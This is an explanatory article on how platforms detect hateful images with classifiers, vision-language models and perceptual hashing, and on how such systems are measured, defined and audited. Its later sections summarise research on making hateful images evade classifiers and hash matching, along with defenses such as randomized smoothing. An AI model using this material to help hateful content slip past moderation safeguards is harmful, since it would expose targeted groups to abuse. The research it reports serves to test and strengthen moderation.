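# Automated moderation of hateful images: how the classifiers work and where they have been evaded

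## What hateful images are and how moderation systems process them

A hateful image attacks or demeans people because of a protected trait such as race, religion, sex or disability. Social networks, image hosts and the companies behind AI image generators use software to find such images, mostly because of the volume. People post billions of items a day on Facebook and Instagram, far more than Meta's thousands of reviewers could check, according to Meta's *How technology detects violations*, a company page updated in October 2023. Most removals on those two networks are automatic. The software can miss a hateful image or remove a harmless one.

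### Symbols, memes and caricatures

The main moderation tool is the classifier, a model that assigns an image a label, such as hateful or not hateful, or a score for that label. The content it has to recognize varies widely. *UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024), a test of image-safety classifiers, takes its definition of hate from OpenAI's content policy for the image generator DALL·E, which covers hateful symbols, negative stereotypes and comparisons of groups to animals or objects. For detection, it helps to sort hateful images by where their meaning comes from.

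Some images show a hate symbol, which is a sign, flag or figure that a hateful movement uses to identify itself or to target a group, such as a swastika on a flag. Because a single shape carries the meaning, a model can learn to recognize it from examples. The shape alone doesn't show that an image is hateful, since museums and history books also show swastikas.

A meme is a picture with words on it that many people share and alter, and it can be hateful even when neither the picture nor the words are hateful alone. For example, the words "time to call pest control" are ordinary over a photograph of ants in a kitchen but dehumanizing over a photograph of a refugee family. *Unpacking Hateful Memes* (2025) therefore defines detection as judging the image and text together. On Hateful Memes, a standard test set, models that used only the picture or only the words did substantially worse than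 models that combined them.

Caricatures can demean a group without any words. *AnimalFarm* (Chu, Leng and colleagues, 2026), a study of hateful pictures with animal characters, gives the example of Nazi propaganda that drew Jewish people as rats and octopuses. The stereotype lies in the face, clothing, props and setting, or in what the figures do to each other. To collect scenes like this, the researchers went through 792 images from 4chan's politics board in March 2026 and kept the 35 that two annotators both accepted. They excluded images that relied mainly on text, so these figures can't be used to estimate how common hateful images are on the board.

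The kinds overlap. A meme can include a hate symbol, and a caricature can pick up a caption as people repost it.

### From upload to decision

Moderation systems tend to share the same parts. The Atlantic Council's *Scaling Trust on the Web* (2023), a think-tank report, lists classifiers, tools that match uploads to previously identified content, rules engines that process the results, and consoles where people review individual cases.

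The system compares an uploaded image with images that reviewers have already judged hateful. It computes a perceptual hash, a short code that changes little when the image changes little, and looks for a close match in a list of stored codes. A match lets the service repeat its earlier decision at once. Near-matches are harder to judge. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) gives an example from health misinformation: a screenshot of a false headline is still false even though it includes a whole menu bar that the original lacks, while an almost identical image with two words changed is true. Memes raise the same problem, because a new caption can reverse the meaning.

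If nothing matches, the image goes to one or more classifiers. Bluesky, a social network with nearly 40 million users, is unusually open about this stage. It publishes its moderation labels, and in April 2024 it published the code for its automatic rules. In *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026), Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues used both to trace how Bluesky processes an image. Bluesky sends the image to Hive, a company that sells image classifiers, and Hive returns 128 scores between 0 and 1, each for a visual concept such as heavy bleeding or sexual activity.

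Another step extracts any words from the picture and passes them to a text model. This takes time, so some systems do it only for certain images. The child-safety system in *KidsNanny* (2026) runs a fast visual classifier on every image and a slower text model only when the classifier's result is unsafe or ambiguous or when the image contains text. The pest-control meme would reach the text model because of its caption, even if the photograph looked harmless.

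A rules engine then combines the system's scores and compares them with thresholds to reach a decision. Under Bluesky's rules, a self-harm score of 0.96 or more triggers the self-harm label, and sexual images go through a series of checks in a fixed order. OpenAI's free moderation service also returns scores from 0 to 1, which the company advises developers to treat as signals for their own policy and not as automatic blocking decisions.

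The next step depends on the service. Meta's enforcement system can delete a post, demote it so that fewer people see it, send it to human reviewers, or leave it alone. Bluesky attaches labels that hide a post or put a warning over it. Software works much faster than people. On Bluesky in 2025, the median delay between a post and its label was under ten seconds for pornography and 13 days for "intolerant", the label for discrimination against protected groups, which staff apply by hand. Bluesky's moderators mostly review content that someone has reported, so a hateful image may go unreviewed until someone reports it. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI*, updated in March 2026, describes a phased move to AI-first enforcement in which people still make the most complex decisions.

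### Embeddings, CLIP, OCR and vision-language models

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents an image or a text so that similar items lie close together. Closeness is usually measured by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two lists treated as arrows, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Singh and colleagues represented each post as an embedding of 2,048 numbers. For each of 336 images that Bluesky had labeled as sexual, graphic or self-harm content, they searched 40 million posts for the most similar image without a label. Of these neighbors, 289 triggered no rule, and annotators judged only 36 of those 289 harmful. An embedding mixes topic, style and layout, and a near neighbor of a harmful image is often harmless.

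CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, puts images and text in the same embedding space. One network turns images into embeddings, another does the same for captions, and training on image-caption pairs adjusts both so that each image's embedding is close to its own caption's and far from the others. A developer can then compare an image directly with a phrase. Many classifiers also use CLIP as their first stage. In the design that Qu and colleagues describe, CLIP produces the image's embedding, and a small added component, the head, classifies it as safe or unsafe. Q16, a widely used classifier of this family, compares the image's embedding with two learned text embeddings, one for morally positive images and one for morally negative ones.

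Optical character recognition (OCR) locates the regions of a picture that contain writing and converts each into text, which a text classifier or a language model can then process. Any character it misreads stays wrong in the later steps. OCR also outputs the words without their picture, so from the pest-control meme it would extract only five harmless words.

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and answers in text. The developer can put the definition of hate into the instruction, so a change of policy may not require new training. Qu and colleagues tested three versions of the instruction on GPT-4V, a 2023 OpenAI model, and found that the wording affected its performance. When simply asked to classify the image as safe or unsafe, it reached an overall F1 (a combined measure, defined below) of 0.61. With the two versions that added the policy's definitions, it reached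 0.68 and 0.71. GPT-4V answered in free text, so the researchers needed a second, smaller model to sort the answers into safe, unsafe and uncertain. A guard model is a vision-language model trained specifically to judge content against a safety policy.

### Measures

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 images are hateful and the other 900 are harmless. A system flags 80 of the hateful images and 45 of the harmless ones, 125 in all.

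Recall is the share of hateful images that the system flags: 80 of 100, or 0.80. Precision is the share of flagged images that are hateful: 80 of 125, or 0.64. The false positive rate is the share of harmless images that the system flags: 45 of 900, or 5%. Precision, unlike the other two, also falls as hateful images become rarer. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × (0.64 × 0.80) / (0.64 + 0.80) = 0.71

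The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers, so flagging all 1,000 images would give an F1 of only 0.18, with a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.10. Accuracy is a poor guide here because the system classifies 935 of the 1,000 images correctly, but a system that flagged nothing would classify 900 correctly.

These figures hold for one threshold. Lowering it raises recall and usually the false positive rate too. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, can be used to compare classifiers without choosing a threshold. It is the probability that a classifier scores a random hateful image above a random harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1. However, a classifier with a good AUROC may still have no usable threshold. A service that can tolerate only one false alarm per thousand harmless images depends on a small part of the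 curve, and the average over the whole curve can hide low recall there.

Robust accuracy is the share of correctly classified images that stay correctly classified after someone alters them. Qu and colleagues measured it this way, altering only images that the classifier had got right. If a classifier gets 60 of 100 images right and still gets 54 of those right after they are altered, its robust accuracy is 90%, even though it misclassified 40 of the original images.

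Recall is harder to measure than precision on a live service, because nobody knows how many harmful posts the service contains. Singh and colleagues estimated both for Bluesky, using two samples. Annotators agreed that 83.7% of 1,000 posts Bluesky had labeled were harmful, which is the precision. They found 27 harmful posts in a random sample of 1,000, and Bluesky had labeled 6 of them, a recall of 22.2%. With so few cases, the true recall could plausibly be from about 10% to 40%. The samples also covered every kind of harm, in text as well as images, so this figure is not the recall for hateful images.

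### Errors, coverage gaps and evasions

Low recall does not show why a system missed particular images. The system may have made an ordinary error, misclassifying an unaltered image of a kind it is meant to detect. Of the 36 harmful neighbors that Bluesky's system had overlooked, 22 scored between 0.55 and the threshold on a class that the rules use. A lower threshold would catch some of them but would also produce more false positives. Errors also come from distribution shift, a difference between a classifier's training images and those it processes in use. Qu and colleagues found that several classifiers trained only on real-world pictures did worse on AI-generated ones.

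The other 14 posts scored high only on classes that Bluesky's rules ignore, so changing the thresholds would not have helped. This is a coverage gap, a kind of image that a system was never built to detect. Hive returns ten classes for hate imagery, and the rules in Bluesky's published code use none of them. The code dates from 2024 and may have changed, though it still reproduced 311 of 336 automatic Bluesky labels when Singh and colleagues ran it.

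Commercial services have gaps of the same sort. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) marks the hate category as text only, and an image sent without text gets a hate score of 0. Hive's class for Nazi symbols excludes the symbols of other white-supremacist groups, according to its *Visual Moderation*. When Chu and colleagues submitted 30 hateful images of people from Wikimedia Commons to OpenAI's service and Amazon's Rekognition, neither flagged any, while GPT-5.5, a general-purpose model with a written definition of hate, flagged all 30. OpenAI's result follows from its service's design. Amazon's probably does too, since its cloud division, AWS, lists only symbol categories under hate: Nazi Party, White Supremacy and Extremist. The test doesn't measure how well either service detects the content it does cover.

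An evasion is a change of form that makes a system miss a hateful image of a kind it is meant to detect, whether or not anyone intended the change. Showing that one has happened requires testing the same hateful content before and after the change, as *Hate in Plain Sight* (2025) did by running six classifiers on hate messages shown plainly and on the messages hidden in AI-generated scenes. Chu and colleagues compared matched pairs of images. Q16's hateful score for one anti-Asian caricature fell from 0.734 to 0.342 when a cat replaced the person in the same scene. They had picked pairs in which Q16 got the human version right and the animal version wrong, so this example doesn't show how often the failure occurs. Q16's recall on the two collections doesn't show that either. It was 80% on the 30 images of people and 57% on 4,370 images of animal and other non-human characters, but many of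 the latter come from different scenes, and Chu and colleagues warn against comparing recall across their image sets.

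## How policies and labels define a hateful image

Recall, precision and the other measures compare a classifier's output with labels that people assigned. Developers also train the classifier on thousands of labeled images, adjusting it until its outputs match the labels. The classifier learns the annotators' decisions, including their mistakes and any gaps in the policy they followed. Some vision-language models are used without this training, but researchers still score them against labels.

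Most labels are based on a written policy. For UnsafeBench, Qu and colleagues broke the definitions in OpenAI's DALL·E policy into search terms, had a language model suggest more, and used the resulting 158 terms to find images. Three of the researchers then labeled the images using the same definitions. The policy's wording therefore affected both which images entered the benchmark and how they were labeled.

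### What the written policies cover

Meta's *Hateful Conduct* policy, which covers Facebook, Instagram and Threads, defines hateful conduct as a direct attack on people, rather than concepts or institutions, because of a protected characteristic such as race, religion, caste, disability or gender identity. It bans comparing protected groups to animals, in writing or in pictures, and gives specific examples, such as comparing Jewish people to rats. It bans only those stereotypes "historically linked to intimidation or violence", such as blackface and the claim that Jewish people control financial institutions. A separate policy, *Dangerous Organizations and Individuals*, bans the symbols of hate groups but lets people report on, neutrally discuss or condemn those groups.

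The label also depends on the target. Meta protects refugees and migrants only from the most severe class of attacks, which includes animal comparisons. Its rules therefore prohibit a cartoon that shows a religious group as dirty but allow the same cartoon about migrants. They prohibit a cartoon that shows either group as insects. Meta loosened its rules in January 2025. Examples from the company's guidance, published by The Intercept (2025), allow users to call immigrants filthy and to generalize about how a group behaves, but comparisons to animals are still prohibited. Some images that used to break the rules are therefore now permitted. A classifier trained on the older labels would keep flagging them until Meta retrained it or stopped acting on those scores.

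OpenAI's DALL·E policy covered negative stereotypes without Meta's historical condition. In March 2025 the company began to let ChatGPT generate hate symbols such as swastikas in educational or neutral contexts, provided that the image doesn't clearly praise or endorse an extremist agenda. Joanne Jang, who led OpenAI's work on model behavior, wrote in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* that a complete ban could prevent meaningful conversations, since swastikas also appear in educational and cultural settings. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, from September 2026, reports hate and extremism as separate categories but defines neither, so outsiders can't tell which one covers a Nazi flag.

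Cloud moderation services differ more in how they define hate. Amazon's Rekognition limits its hate categories to symbols, so it has no category for a caricature of Jewish people as rats, which both Meta's rules and the DALL·E policy cover. *SafeVision* (Xu, Pan and colleagues, 2025), a paper on a guard model for images, reports that Microsoft's Azure service returns a severity score for hate. The customer then chooses the level at which an image counts as hateful.

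Researchers often write their own definitions. SafeVision's hate category repeats OpenAI's wording and adds examples, including the Confederate flag, the Celtic cross, and the skull and crossbones. Read literally, the definition covers Celtic crosses on gravestones and the skull and crossbones on poison labels. It also includes bullying of individuals, which the DALL·E policy puts in a separate harassment category. A classifier's recall on "hate" therefore can't be compared directly between SafeVision's data and UnsafeBench.

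### Lists of hate symbols

Symbols change faster than definitions, so annotators and policy teams need reference lists. The best-known public list is Hate on Display, a database kept by the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), a Jewish civil rights organization. The ADL launched it in 2000 for police officers, school officials and others, and it held nearly 200 entries by September 2019, according to CBS News' *'OK' Hand Gesture, 'Bowlcut' Added To Hate Symbols Database*. The ADL shows each symbol as extremists use it, on clothing, in graffiti or as a tattoo. It adds symbols once they are in common use among extremists, so the list always lags somewhat.

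The "OK" hand gesture shows both the lag and a second problem, ambiguity. WHYY's *The 'OK' hand gesture is now listed as a symbol of hate* reported that the ADL added it in 2019 with 35 other entries, after people on message boards such as 4chan had spent years using it in memes. Most people who make the gesture still mean that all is well, so a detector that flagged every photograph of it would mostly flag harmless ones. The ADL warns against a "rush to judgment" over a listed symbol, because many have other meanings that an entry may not mention.

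Meta keeps its own list and doesn't publish it, on the grounds that publication would help people get around enforcement and could endanger its staff. Some of its structure became public through the Oversight Board, the body that reviews Meta's content decisions. According to the Oversight Board's *Symbols Adopted by Dangerous Organizations* (2025), Meta sorts symbols into three groups:

- a very short list of notorious symbols that hateful or violent organizations use heavily, which Meta's ordinary moderation treats as violations in themselves
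- a much longer list of symbols that appear mostly in connection with such groups, which ordinary moderation also removes unless the post falls under an exception, such as political discussion
- a very short list of symbols that also have common harmless uses, which specialist staff judge case by case

Meta updates the second list continuously but told the Board that it had never completed a systematic audit of the first or the third. An outdated entry in either could produce wrong labels for years. The Board recommended regular audits, published criteria, and coverage of hateful movements in all parts of the world. In its reply, *Symbols Adopted By Dangerous Organizations* (2025), Meta agreed only to assess whether such a process was feasible. It said it already has a system that detects when a stored image starts to match many harmless posts, which prompts staff to reconsider the image.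 This system can detect a symbol that causes too many removals, but not one that is missing from the list.

### One shape, opposite labels

Hindus draw the swastika on doorsteps and account books as a sign of good fortune. Buddhist temples display it, and it is part of the emblem of Jainism. The Nazi version is usually black, tilted by 45 degrees and set in a white circle on red. These cues help tell them apart, but the Nazis also used upright swastikas, and neo-Nazi graffiti often has neither the circle nor the colors. An annotator therefore has to look at the surroundings, such as a temple gate, a wedding invitation or a defaced synagogue.

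Sometimes the picture alone isn't enough to tell whether a post is hateful. A museum and someone celebrating a Nazi rally can post the same photograph of it. Meta requires people who post such material to make their intent clear, and removes the post by default if they don't. A Meta moderator therefore labels a rally photograph without a caption "remove", although the same photograph would be harmless in a history textbook.

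Purpose also matters in German law. Section 86a of the Criminal Code makes it an offense to publicly display the symbols of unconstitutional organizations, including the Nazi Party, but exempts uses that serve art, science, research, teaching, civic education or reporting on current or historical events. In 2007 the Federal Court of Justice ruled that displaying a swastika in a way that plainly opposes Nazism, such as crossed out, is not an offense. A classifier that learned to label every swastika "hateful" would flag film stills, textbook pages and anti-Nazi badges. An image can be legal in Germany but break a platform's rules, or the reverse. Meta applies its own policy first and gives users in the European Union a separate form for reporting content they believe breaks their country's law.

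The Oversight Board's three cases, all from Instagram, show how much a label can depend on details. Two posts involved the Odal rune, a letter of an old Germanic alphabet that the Nazis adopted. In one, a woman wore an iron cross with a swastika and a shirt showing a rifle and the slogan "Defend Europe", and the caption combined the rune with a rifle drawn in text symbols. The other showed drawings of the rune wrapped around a sword, with a quotation from a German nationalist writer and a short history of the letter that left out the Nazis. Meta removed the first post and left the second up, and the Board agreed with both decisions. The rune appeared only in the caption of the first post, so a classifier that received just the photographs would have needed the other cues.

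The third post showed a woman whose face covering bore the words "Slavic Army" and the Kolovrat, a type of swastika that both neo-Nazis and some neo-pagans use. The Board was split but upheld the post's removal. The majority found that it glorified white nationalism, which is more serious than Meta's finding that it referred to a hateful ideology. A minority saw no violation and disputed any automatic link between Slavic pride and white nationalism. The Board's experts had months to deliberate, outside advisers and Meta's answers to their questions. An annotator paid to label thousands of images has none of these, and the label that reaches the classifier records only the decision, not any doubt about it.

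### How far annotators agree

Researchers measure the doubt by having several people label the same images. The simplest figure is raw agreement, the share of cases in which two annotators chose the same label. Some of this agreement would happen by chance, and kappa statistics subtract it:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the observed agreement, and Pₑ is the agreement expected if annotators assigned labels at random while using each label as often as they do now. A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Cohen's kappa compares two annotators, while Fleiss' kappa works for any number by averaging agreement over all pairs.

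UnsafeBench's annotators had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.47, which Qu and colleagues call moderate. It was 0.49 for real-world images and 0.46 for AI-generated ones. The final labels were safe for 47% of the images, unsafe for 31% and not applicable for 22%. With those shares, two annotators would agree about 37% of the time by chance, so a kappa of 0.47 implies that they chose the same label about two thirds of the time. The figure covers 11 categories, from violence to spam, rather than hate alone, and some of the disagreement must concern which images were too blurry or garbled to judge. The researchers dropped those images before testing any classifier.

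Annotators of Hateful Illusion, the dataset of hidden messages behind *Hate in Plain Sight*, reached an agreement score of 0.78. The researchers had chosen the hate messages in advance, so the annotators mainly had to judge whether a given message was visible in the picture. That is a narrower question than "Is this image unsafe?", which requires an annotator to interpret both the image and the policy and then judge one against the other, and people can differ at each step.

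AnthroHate, a dataset of hateful images with animal characters, has a raw agreement of 96%, which can't be compared with the other two figures because the corresponding kappa depends on the share of images that are hateful. If half are hateful, chance agreement is 0.50 and kappa is 0.92. If 95% are hateful, as can happen in a collection assembled to contain hate, chance agreement is 0.905 and kappa is only 0.58.

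Clear rules for borderline cases can improve agreement as much as a narrow question can. Kmainasi, Shahroor and colleagues (2026), in *AHA-MEMES*, had three trained native speakers label Arabic memes as hateful or not. Their guidelines settled two common disputes in advance by excluding attacks on groups that themselves promote hate, such as terrorist organizations, and insults unrelated to a protected trait. The average Cohen's kappa was 0.91 for whether a meme was hateful, 0.75 for the type of attack, such as mocking, dehumanization or incitement, and 0.67 for the type of harmless meme, such as humor or sarcasm. The high agreement on whether a meme was hateful shows that people who trained together applied one rule consistently, but other Arabic speakers might still reject that rule.

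Disagreement among annotators limits how well a test can measure a classifier's accuracy. Suppose that 90% of a test's labels are correct under a careful reading of the policy, and that the classifier's errors are unrelated to the annotators' errors. A perfect classifier would then score 90%, a 95% accurate one would score 86%, and a 90% accurate one would score 82%. A majority vote reduces careless errors. For example, if three annotators are each right 85% of the time, independently, their majority is right 94% of the time. Voting does not correct a misreading of the policy that all the annotators share.

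A classifier's score can also come out too high when its errors are related to errors in the labels. To build their main dataset, Xu and colleagues kept an image only if four vision-language models all agreed that it fit the category. One of the four was the model from which they built the larger version of SafeVision. SafeVision's 92.0% accuracy on this dataset therefore partly reflects agreement with a related model, and requiring unanimity had already removed many of the images on which models disagree. SafeVision also reached 91.3% on a set labeled by hand, but that set has no hate category.

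Label errors matter most when the measured rate is very low. OpenAI reports that, for ChatGPT Images 2.5, 0.36% of the prompts designed to produce hateful images led to an unsafe image that its safeguards missed. Software assigned the policy labels, and OpenAI acknowledges that they may contain errors. Mislabeling 1% of the images would be enough to make that figure unreliable.

### Labels across languages and cultures

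Annotators from the same country may agree with each other but disagree with annotators from other countries. Díaz, Dev and colleagues (2023) warned in *SoUnD Framework*, a Google guide to auditing training data, that whether an image is offensive often depends on the cultural context. Bui and colleagues (2025), cited by Kmainasi and colleagues, measured this effect for memes. Annotators from five countries agreed on 74% of the labels, and annotators from the United States and India agreed on 67%. If hateful and harmless labels were equally common, these figures would correspond to kappas of about 0.48 and 0.34. A classifier that matched American labels perfectly would thus be wrong on about a third of the memes by Indian labels, even if it made no errors in image recognition.

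Until recently, there were few hateful memes in most languages for training or testing classifiers. Bui and colleagues' dataset has parallel versions of its memes in several languages, but only 300 memes in each. Datasets exist in Bengali, Tamil and Malayalam, but they differ in size and in what their labels mean. Labels also vary among the Arabic datasets. ArMeme (2024) labels 5,725 memes for propaganda, AraHarMeme (2026) sorts 5,313 by three levels of harmfulness, and a 2025 shared task labels 3,562 as hateful or not. Several other Arabic datasets reuse images from ArMeme. Propaganda need not attack anyone for a protected trait, so classifiers trained on these datasets learn to detect different things.

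AHA-Memes contains 5,000 Arabic memes from Facebook, Instagram, Pinterest and X, which human annotators labeled for hatefulness and type of attack. Of these, 1,850 (37%) are hateful, but this share is a poor guide to how common hate is on those platforms, because Kmainasi and colleagues picked pages likely to carry hateful memes and had a vision-language model, Gemma 3, give 71,000 memes preliminary labels before choosing which to send to the annotators. If Gemma tends to miss hate that depends on a local reference, such memes may be scarcer in the dataset than online, and a classifier would then do better on the dataset than in use. The researchers also discarded memes without readable text, which excludes wordless caricatures.

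Some types of attack have few examples. Mocking appears in 1,007 memes but calls for exclusion in only 17. Three of those are in the test set, so one mistake changes recall for that type by 33 points. Gemini 3.1 Pro labeled a further 66,000 memes, and no person has checked those labels. Kmainasi and colleagues offer these memes as raw material for training and report their main results only on the memes that people labeled.

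## Matching uploads against known hateful images

The oldest automated method matches uploads against images that people have already judged hateful. Microsoft and Dartmouth College built an early matching system, PhotoDNA, in 2009 to find images of child sexual abuse, according to *Overview of Perceptual Hashing Technology* (2022) by Ofcom, the British communications regulator. The technique does not depend on the subject of the image, so it can match a propaganda poster just as well.

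### From exact copies to near copies

The system compares short codes, called hashes, instead of the images themselves. Any change to the file, even to one pixel, produces a completely different cryptographic hash. Two files with the same cryptographic hash are almost certainly identical, so false matches are negligible. But the match fails if someone resizes the picture or an app compresses it.

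A perceptual hash gives similar images similar codes. PhotoDNA is one, and PDQ, which Meta released as open-source software in 2019, is another. Documentation for a third-party version of PDQ on pkg.go.dev describes how the program computes the code:

1. Shrink the image to at most 512 by 512 pixels.
2. Discard the color, keep the brightness, and smooth the result down to a grid of 64 by 64 values.
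3. Apply a discrete cosine transform, which describes the grid as a sum of wave patterns, from broad slopes between light and dark to fine ripples. Keep the strengths of 256 of the broadest patterns.
4. Find the median strength, and write 1 for every pattern above it and 0 for the rest.

To compare two images, the system counts the positions at which their codes differ, a number known as the Hamming distance. If the count is no higher than a chosen threshold, the system treats the images as a match.

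A toy version that keeps only 16 patterns shows why small changes do little harm. The second row is the same picture after compression.

| Image | Strengths of the 16 patterns | Median | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored image | 52, −18, 7, 3, −25, 14, −6, 9, 11, −4, 2, −13, 5, −9, 1, −2 | 1.5 | 1011 0101 1010 1000 |
| Compressed copy | 50, −17, 8, 2, −24, 13, −6, 8, 10, −5, 1, −12, 4, −8, 3, −2 | 1.5 | 1011 0101 1000 1010 |

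Most of the strengths changed, but only the eleventh and fifteenth crossed the median. The codes therefore differ in 2 of 16 places, and with a threshold of 2 the images match.

### Choosing the threshold

Suppose another copy has a large new caption, and its code differs from the stored one in 4 places. A threshold of 2 misses it, and a threshold of 4 catches it. The looser threshold also matches more unrelated images. Half the bits in each toy code are always 1, so there are 12,870 possible codes, of which 65 lie within 2 places of the stored one and 849 lie within 4. If unrelated images were spread evenly over the codes, about 1 in 200 would match at the first threshold and 1 in 15 at the second.

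PDQ's codes have 256 bits, so two random codes would differ in about 128 places, far above the recommended matching threshold of 31. But pictures with large plain areas tend to get similar codes, so PDQ also computes a quality score to flag images with too little detail for a reliable match.

Researchers have used real pictures to measure the trade-off between catching altered copies and avoiding false matches. *Re-purposing Perceptual Hashing based Client Side Scanning for Physical Surveillance* (2022), a study of scanning on users' own devices, allowed PDQ codes to differ in up to 32.5% of their bits, about 83 of 256, to catch more altered copies. At that setting, 1% of harmless images matched, which would mean 10 million false matches for every billion harmless uploads. *Understanding the Use of Fauxtography on Social Media* (2020), a study of misleading pictures on Twitter, used pHash,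 an older method related to PDQ. After checking 76,067 pairs by hand, the researchers found the best balance at a distance of 6, where precision was 0.89 and recall was 0.69, meaning that almost a third of the true matches were missed.

No threshold can make the method match images by meaning rather than appearance. In Ofcom's example, two similar photographs of different hamburgers may match, but two very different photographs of the same hamburger aren't expected to. Similarly, two artists' drawings of the same antisemitic stereotype have unrelated codes, while a hateful meme's code may differ by only a few bits from that of a harmless meme made from the same picture. The method also can't find a hateful image that nobody has stored yet, as the digital rights group CDT (2022) pointed out in a comment on Meta's collection of known images.

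### Shared databases and company banks

Companies can share their codes without sharing the pictures. The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), a nonprofit, runs a shared database of these codes. GIFCT began in 2017 with four member companies and had 39 by the end of 2025. Members include Meta, Microsoft and Discord. X, one of the founders, left in 2025.

GIFCT's *2025 Annual and Transparency Report* (2026) reports about 2.4 million hashes in the database, representing some 329,000 distinct images, 79,000 videos and 200 texts. That is nearly six hashes per item, presumably because altered copies get their own hashes. The total of 408,000 items may be out of date, since GIFCT (2025) gave the same number a year earlier and members added about 123,500 hashes in between.

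The database covers terrorist and violent extremist material, so a racist caricature with no link to violent extremism doesn't qualify, even if many members ban it. It started with images and videos from groups on the United Nations' list of al-Qaeda and Islamic State entities, and later took in attackers' own footage, manifestos and branded propaganda. Most of the hashes have a label for the type of behavior, and about three quarters of those labels are for glorifying terrorist acts. About 13% of all hashes are linked to particular attacks, including those on two mosques in Christchurch and a synagogue in Halle.

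When a member finds a match, it decides what to do under its own rules, and nothing is removed automatically. Companies define these categories differently, so the same match can be handled differently from one member to another. Ofcom warns that outsiders may be unable to tell why a hash is in a database, or whether it should be. Members can comment on each other's entries, but by the end of 2025 only about 2% of the hashes had any feedback, nearly all of it in agreement. Researchers have reconstructed recognizable images from PDQ and PhotoDNA hashes, so GIFCT's claim that its hashes can't be turned back into the original content is too strong for perceptual hashes in general.

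In 2022 Ofcom knew of shared databases for child abuse, terrorism and intimate images published without consent, but none for other harmful content. For most hateful images, a company therefore relies on its own collection. Meta calls its collections Media Matching Service banks. According to the Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022), each bank covers a policy, such as hate speech, or part of one, and Meta decides what happens when an image matches. A bank can also hold images that reviewers have found harmless, so that the system ignores copies of them. The system can check new uploads or existing posts.

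### Searching with learned embeddings

A service can also store an embedding of each known image and look for uploads whose embeddings are close to it. Depending on the embedding model's training, a close match can be an altered copy of the known image or a different image of something similar.

*Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni, 2026) shows the difference in a benchmark of 21 ways of matching images. The researchers altered 2,000 product photographs in many ways and searched for the originals among 98,985 stored images. The table gives the share of altered copies for which the right original came first in the search, and the share that also passed a strict threshold, which allows one false match in ten million comparisons.

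| Method | Right original ranked first | Also passed the strict threshold |
|---|---|---|
| PDQ | 57.9% | 49.5% |
| CLIP (an open version) | 86.4% | 35.6% |
| DINOv2, a general-purpose image model | 87.2% | 65.0% |
| Best model trained to recognize copies | 91.9% | 75.5% |

All the methods worked on compressed and resized images. The learned models did better mainly when the picture's layout had changed, because a hash like PDQ records where the light and dark areas are. CLIP ranked the right original first far more often than PDQ but did worse at the strict threshold. It places different pictures of similar things close together, so a threshold strict enough to reject those pictures also rejects many real copies. CLIP is therefore better suited to finding candidates for a reviewer than to removing posts automatically.

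Larger collections also require stricter matching. At one false match in ten million comparisons, a database of 2.4 million codes would produce an average of 0.24 false matches per harmless upload. Kazempourradi and colleagues calculate that with ten million stored images, the rate per comparison would have to be a hundred times lower to keep false matches below 1% of uploads.

Near-copies caused most of the false matches. For example, the catalog contained the same artwork on different phone cases. The researchers initially removed or grouped such variants. When they left them in as separate items, every method's detection rate fell to 24% or less, even at a looser threshold that let 1% of unrelated uploads match. The test included no memes, but a meme template with hundreds of captions is a similar case, and some of its versions can be hateful while others are not.

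Embedding search can also start from words, since CLIP puts text and images in the same space. In *Understanding and Detecting Hateful Content Using Contrastive Learning*, presented at the ICWSM conference on social media in 2023, González-Pizarro and Zannettou used CLIP to look for antisemitic and Islamophobic pictures among 5.8 million images posted on 4chan's politics board in 2016 and 2017. They used a text classifier to find the board's most toxic posts, narrowed these by keyword to posts about Jews or Muslims, and labeled the sentences that recurred, which gave them 420 hateful phrases. They then computed the cosine similarity between each phrase and each image and kept every image that scored at least 0.3 with any phrase.

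This produced about 92,000 images, but only 27.6% of the 2,000 that the researchers checked were hateful. Keeping only the images that matched ten or more phrases left about 21,000. On about 4,000 hand-labeled images, this rule had a precision of 0.54, a recall of 0.53 and an F1 of 0.54. The better of two existing systems for hateful memes had an F1 of 0.46. The rule's accuracy of 0.81 was barely above the 0.78 that a system flagging nothing would have scored. The researchers chose both cutoffs using these same images, half of which came from CLIP's matches, so recall over the whole board could be quite different.

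Precision was lower for Islamophobic images (0.43) than for antisemitic ones (0.57), and CLIP linked a picture of a terrorist to phrases about Muslims in general. Both the model and the posts contained prejudice, and a service that removed images based on these matches would be enforcing it. Screenshots with a lot of text caused many of the other false matches.

That study used a 2021 version of CLIP, but Singh and colleagues had the same difficulty with a newer embedding in their 2026 search of Bluesky, which started from harmful images instead of phrases.

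### Altered copies and defenses

In published tests, altered copies of known images have fallen outside the matching thresholds of several perceptual hashes, including PDQ and PhotoDNA, while still looking much the same to people.

One defense is secrecy. Ofcom notes that many of these tests needed a copy of the hash function or knowledge of an image in the database, and that services that compute hashes on their own servers can often detect an attack. PDQ's code is public, so services using it can hide only their threshold and list. But secrecy also prevents outside researchers from finding and correcting weaknesses.

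*Double Down on Defense* (Sun, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested two stronger defenses on eight learned hashes, and neither defense requires retraining. Randomized smoothing adds slight random noise to both images, compares them many times and takes the majority result, so a change tuned to one exact comparison has less effect. Hardening makes small changes to an image before the platform publishes it, so later copies fall further inside the matching threshold.

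Against an attacker who knew everything about the system, the average evasion rate was 98.6% with no defense, 43.8% with smoothing and 11.8% with both parts of the defense. One of the eight hashes makes these averages look better than they should, because it matched every pair of unrelated images with or without the defense. Excluding that hash raises the last figure to 13.5%. The defense also made one hash miss 23.6% of ordinary altered copies, up from 0.5%, and smoothing requires many comparisons instead of one.

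Hardening suits a photographer who wants to trace copies of a picture. It helps less with hateful images, because the person who made the image still has the original and can start from that. For hateful images, 43.8% is probably the more realistic figure. The tests didn't include standard PDQ.

Replacing a weak hashing algorithm is hard because a service can't convert old codes into new ones. It needs the original images, which GIFCT's members delete when their retention periods end.

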